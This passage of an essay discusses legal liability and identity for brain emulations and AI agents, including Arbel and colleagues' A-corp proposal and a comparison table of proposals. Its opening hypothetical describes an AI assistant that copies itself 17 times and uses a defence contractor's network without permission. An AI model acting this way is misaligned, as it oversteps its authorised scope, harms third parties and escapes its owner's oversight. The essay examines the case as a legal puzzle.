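They begin with an invented case in which someone lets an AI assistant speed up their home internet. The assistant makes 17 copies of itself and consults AI systems from several other companies. Three months later, the FBI arrives because the home network has been using a defence contractor's network without permission. Some of the programs involved no longer exist, and nobody can trace the one that approved the connection.

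"Thin" identification links an AI's actions to a human who may have to answer for them, much as banks must know who is behind an account. Arbel and colleagues think this is necessary but not enough, because even careful owners cannot predict or watch everything their agents do. They think the law will also need "thick" identification, which means sorting AI programs into separate, lasting agents that each have a coherent set of goals. Penalties could then target the agent whose behaviour they are meant to change.

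They explain why goals matter with an example of identical twins. Suppose one twin always gets the blame for what the other does. If the guilty twin does not care about her sister, punishing the sister will not deter her, so the law must treat the two separately. Suppose instead that each twin is content as long as either gets what she wants. One might then confess to the other's crimes, or give the other her money so that victims could not claim it. To deter these twins, the law must treat them as one agent and punish both.

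Arbel and colleagues' practical proposal is the "A-corp", a company that humans own and AI programs run. It could hold property, make contracts and be a defendant in court. An act would count as the company's only if the program responsible used the company's digital certificate. AI programs need money and computing power to achieve their goals, so those running an A-corp would have reason to share control only with programs that had the same goals. A-corps run by programs with conflicting goals would tend to run out of money. Arbel and colleagues expect each surviving A-corp to behave like a single agent, so the threat of damages could deter it whether or not its programs were conscious.

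For emulations, thin identification could take the form of a public register of scans and copies that records when each scan took place and who started each emulation. A court could then tell the emulation in Variant D from the one in Variant A, or find out which of two emulations had robbed a bank. After a destructive scan, though, the court might be able to trace the emulation only to a woman who has died and a clinic.

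Thick identification could help a legislature decide whom to threaten with punishment. If Ana plans to make two emulations and will be satisfied if either goes free, the law has to threaten both to deter her. Once the emulations are running, each probably wants to keep itself out of prison, so the law should punish only the one that commits a new crime.

It would not help a court decide who killed the rival, because an agent's goals don't show what it has done. An emulation might count as a different agent if it no longer shared any of Ana's goals, and a stranger who shared all of them might count as part of the same agent as Ana. Goals could also connect the February emulation to the murderer in Variant D. Like Nekhaev, Arbel and colleagues use agency law, but they apply it to agents that somebody has actually put to work.

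An entity like an A-corp might be useful for holding Ana's house, savings and debts, because the victim's family could then sue one defendant, however many emulations there were. The certificate would show which emulations could sell the house. But the entity could not serve a prison sentence, and an emulation with a human mind might reasonably object to a law requiring someone else to own the company that held its property.

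### The proposals compared

Where a proposal does not mention earlier crimes, the table gives what it seems to imply.

| Proposal | Is the emulation a new legal person? | Do old liabilities pass to it? | Who bears them if there are several copies? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muzyka, same person | No | Debts do; guilt presumably does too | Not addressed |
| Muzyka, descendant | Yes | No | The original |
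| Rothblatt, birth certificate | Yes | No | None of the copies |
| Rothblatt, cancelled death certificate | No | Yes | All who share the identity |
| Kanpai and colleagues | Only if the law makes it one | Not addressed; on Kelsen's view, legislation decides | Not addressed |
| Bostrom and Shulman | Not if the original survives as the emulation | Probably | Possibly the copies together |
| Arbel and colleagues, for AI agents | The A-corp is a legal person, but the programs running it are not | The A-corp keeps its own debts; earlier crimes are not addressed | The A-corp |

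### Could the rights pass on without the guilt?

Ana would do best under a law that gave her emulation her house, savings and marriage but not her guilt. One objection to such a law is that rights and duties belong together. *Legal Personhood for Digital Minds*, a series of posts on US law, begins with the American jurist John Chipman Gray's definition of a person as "a subject of legal rights and duties". But this definition does not require anyone who takes over another person's rights to take over their duties too.

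*The Legal Personhood of Artificial Intelligences* (Kurki, 2019) treats legal personhood as a bundle of separate elements. The law already gives some people rights without criminal responsibility. A baby, for example, can own a house but cannot commit a crime.

Whether Ana's preferred law would be consistent depends on why it gives the emulation her rights. If it does so because the emulation is Ana, then the emulation also committed the murder, and the law would need another reason not to punish it. If the emulation is only her heir, the law is consistent, because heirs inherit property but not guilt. They normally receive only what is left after the estate has paid its debts.

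Nobody can inherit Ana's marriage, her vote or a licence to practise medicine, so an emulation that claimed these as its existing rights would have to claim to be her. A legislature could still grant similar rights to the emulation as a new person. English law, for example, lets some widows take over a council tenancy without treating them as their late husbands.

An emulation might claim to be Ana in a case over a house, then deny it when prosecuted. American courts can sometimes stop this through judicial estoppel, a rule that prevents people who won a case with one claim from relying on the opposite claim later. But this rule cannot make an innocent person guilty. If the emulation is not Ana, the court should take back the house, and perhaps the state should charge the emulation with fraud. Its earlier claim would be weak evidence that it is Ana, because remembering her life does not give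 it special knowledge of which theory of identity is true.

Uncertainty about whether the emulation is the same person is a better reason to pass on rights but not guilt. Suppose a legislature thinks it only slightly more likely than not that the emulation is Ana. Giving it her savings would probably be right, and a mistake would cost her other heirs some money. Imprisoning it for 20 years on the same odds would carry almost an even chance of punishing an innocent person. Courts already require stronger proof for a criminal conviction than for a civil judgment. A criminal jury acquitted O. J. Simpson of two killings in 1995, and a civil jury held him liable for the deaths in 1997.

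A law based on this reasoning would still reward offenders who expected to survive a destructive scan. In *From Slaves to Synths*, Chesterman (2026) raises a similar worry that companies could avoid liability if their AI systems were legal persons. If a self-driving car were a legal person and owned nothing, ordering it to pay damages would be "an empty formality". Ana could likewise use her emulation to avoid liability, except that the emulation might be Ana herself.

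The law could remove the financial part of the reward by requiring that the victim's family be paid before the emulation received anything. The emulation would still go free, but with less money. Many countries already let creditors undo transfers that someone made to keep property from them.

Another possibility is to let the emulation choose whether to be Ana, with everything she owned and owed, or a new person with nothing. Heirs in France have a similar choice. They can accept an estate with all its debts, accept it with liability limited to what the estate is worth, or refuse it. This might work for debts, but almost anyone facing 20 years in prison would give up a house to avoid it. The choice also cannot change whether the emulation killed the rival, so it cannot make the emulation guilty or innocent.

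If the law passed on both rights and guilt to the two emulations in Variant C, it could still divide the house between them without dividing the criminal sentence. Pummer similarly allows that successors might share a debt without sharing a punishment.

A government might prefer to transfer Ana's guilt to the emulation but not her rights, so that her relatives take the house and the emulation still goes to prison. This is harder to defend than the scheme Ana would choose. If the emulation is Ana, the state has given away her property while she is still alive, and if it is not, the state has imprisoned an innocent person. Uncertainty would not excuse this, since the government would be treating the emulation as Ana for the prison sentence, where a mistake does the most harm, but not for the house.
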